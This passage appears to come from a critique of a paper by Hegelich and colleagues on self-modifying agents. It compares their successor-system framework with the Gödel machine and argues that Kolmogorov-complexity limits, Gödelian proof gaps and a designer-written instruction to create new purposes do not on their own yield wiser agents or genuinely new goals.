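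Dropping the requirement for proof also has a drawback. The Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite is good by its present utility function. A successor in the new framework only has to be able to describe its predecessor and settle something the predecessor couldn't. The pottery agent could meet both conditions by adopting the axiom that the second kiln stops, then lose money by betting that it does.

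Hegelich and colleagues also prove that a fixed program without outside input can't produce lasting novelty, which they define using Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. For novelty to last, the complexity of the agent's whole history must grow by at least a fixed amount, c, with each new system. But the agent's first n systems can be reproduced from just the program and the number n, which takes about 2 × log2(n) bits to describe. If the program is a million bits long and c is 1, then after two million systems the history would need a complexity of at least two million bits, but about 1,000,042 bits, plus a constant, would be enough to reproduce it.

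Outside information removes this limit, but it doesn't necessarily make the agent wiser. For example, the agent could toss a coin at each stage to decide whether to add an independent sentence of arithmetic or its negation as an axiom. Each toss would supply about one new bit, but about half of the new axioms would be false.

Hegelich and colleagues describe the gaps in their systems as gaps in meaning, and call the range of possible successors a "semantic surplus". But the agent is allowed a verdict only on statements its system can prove or refute, so the gap that Gödel's theorem guarantees is a gap in proof. The missing score for c in the agent's table is not part of that gap, because the agent can refute any claim that U0 gives c a particular value.

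The paper connects these gaps to goals in a separate step. An agent that can only combine a fixed stock of basic purposes will run out of new ones. From cups and plates, for example, it can form at most 16 combinations using "and", "or" and "not". Hegelich and colleagues expect successor systems to provide vocabulary for further purposes, and they give the agent a standing instruction to create new purposes when the old ones run out. But settling whether a kiln stops doesn't give the agent another goal. The agent seeks new goals because of the standing instruction, which its designers have to write.

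Their example of a missing purpose is a group of monkeys that can strike stones together but don't realise that this could start a fire, or that a fire would be worth having. The monkeys lack knowledge about sparks and fire, and they could get some of it by watching a fire burn.
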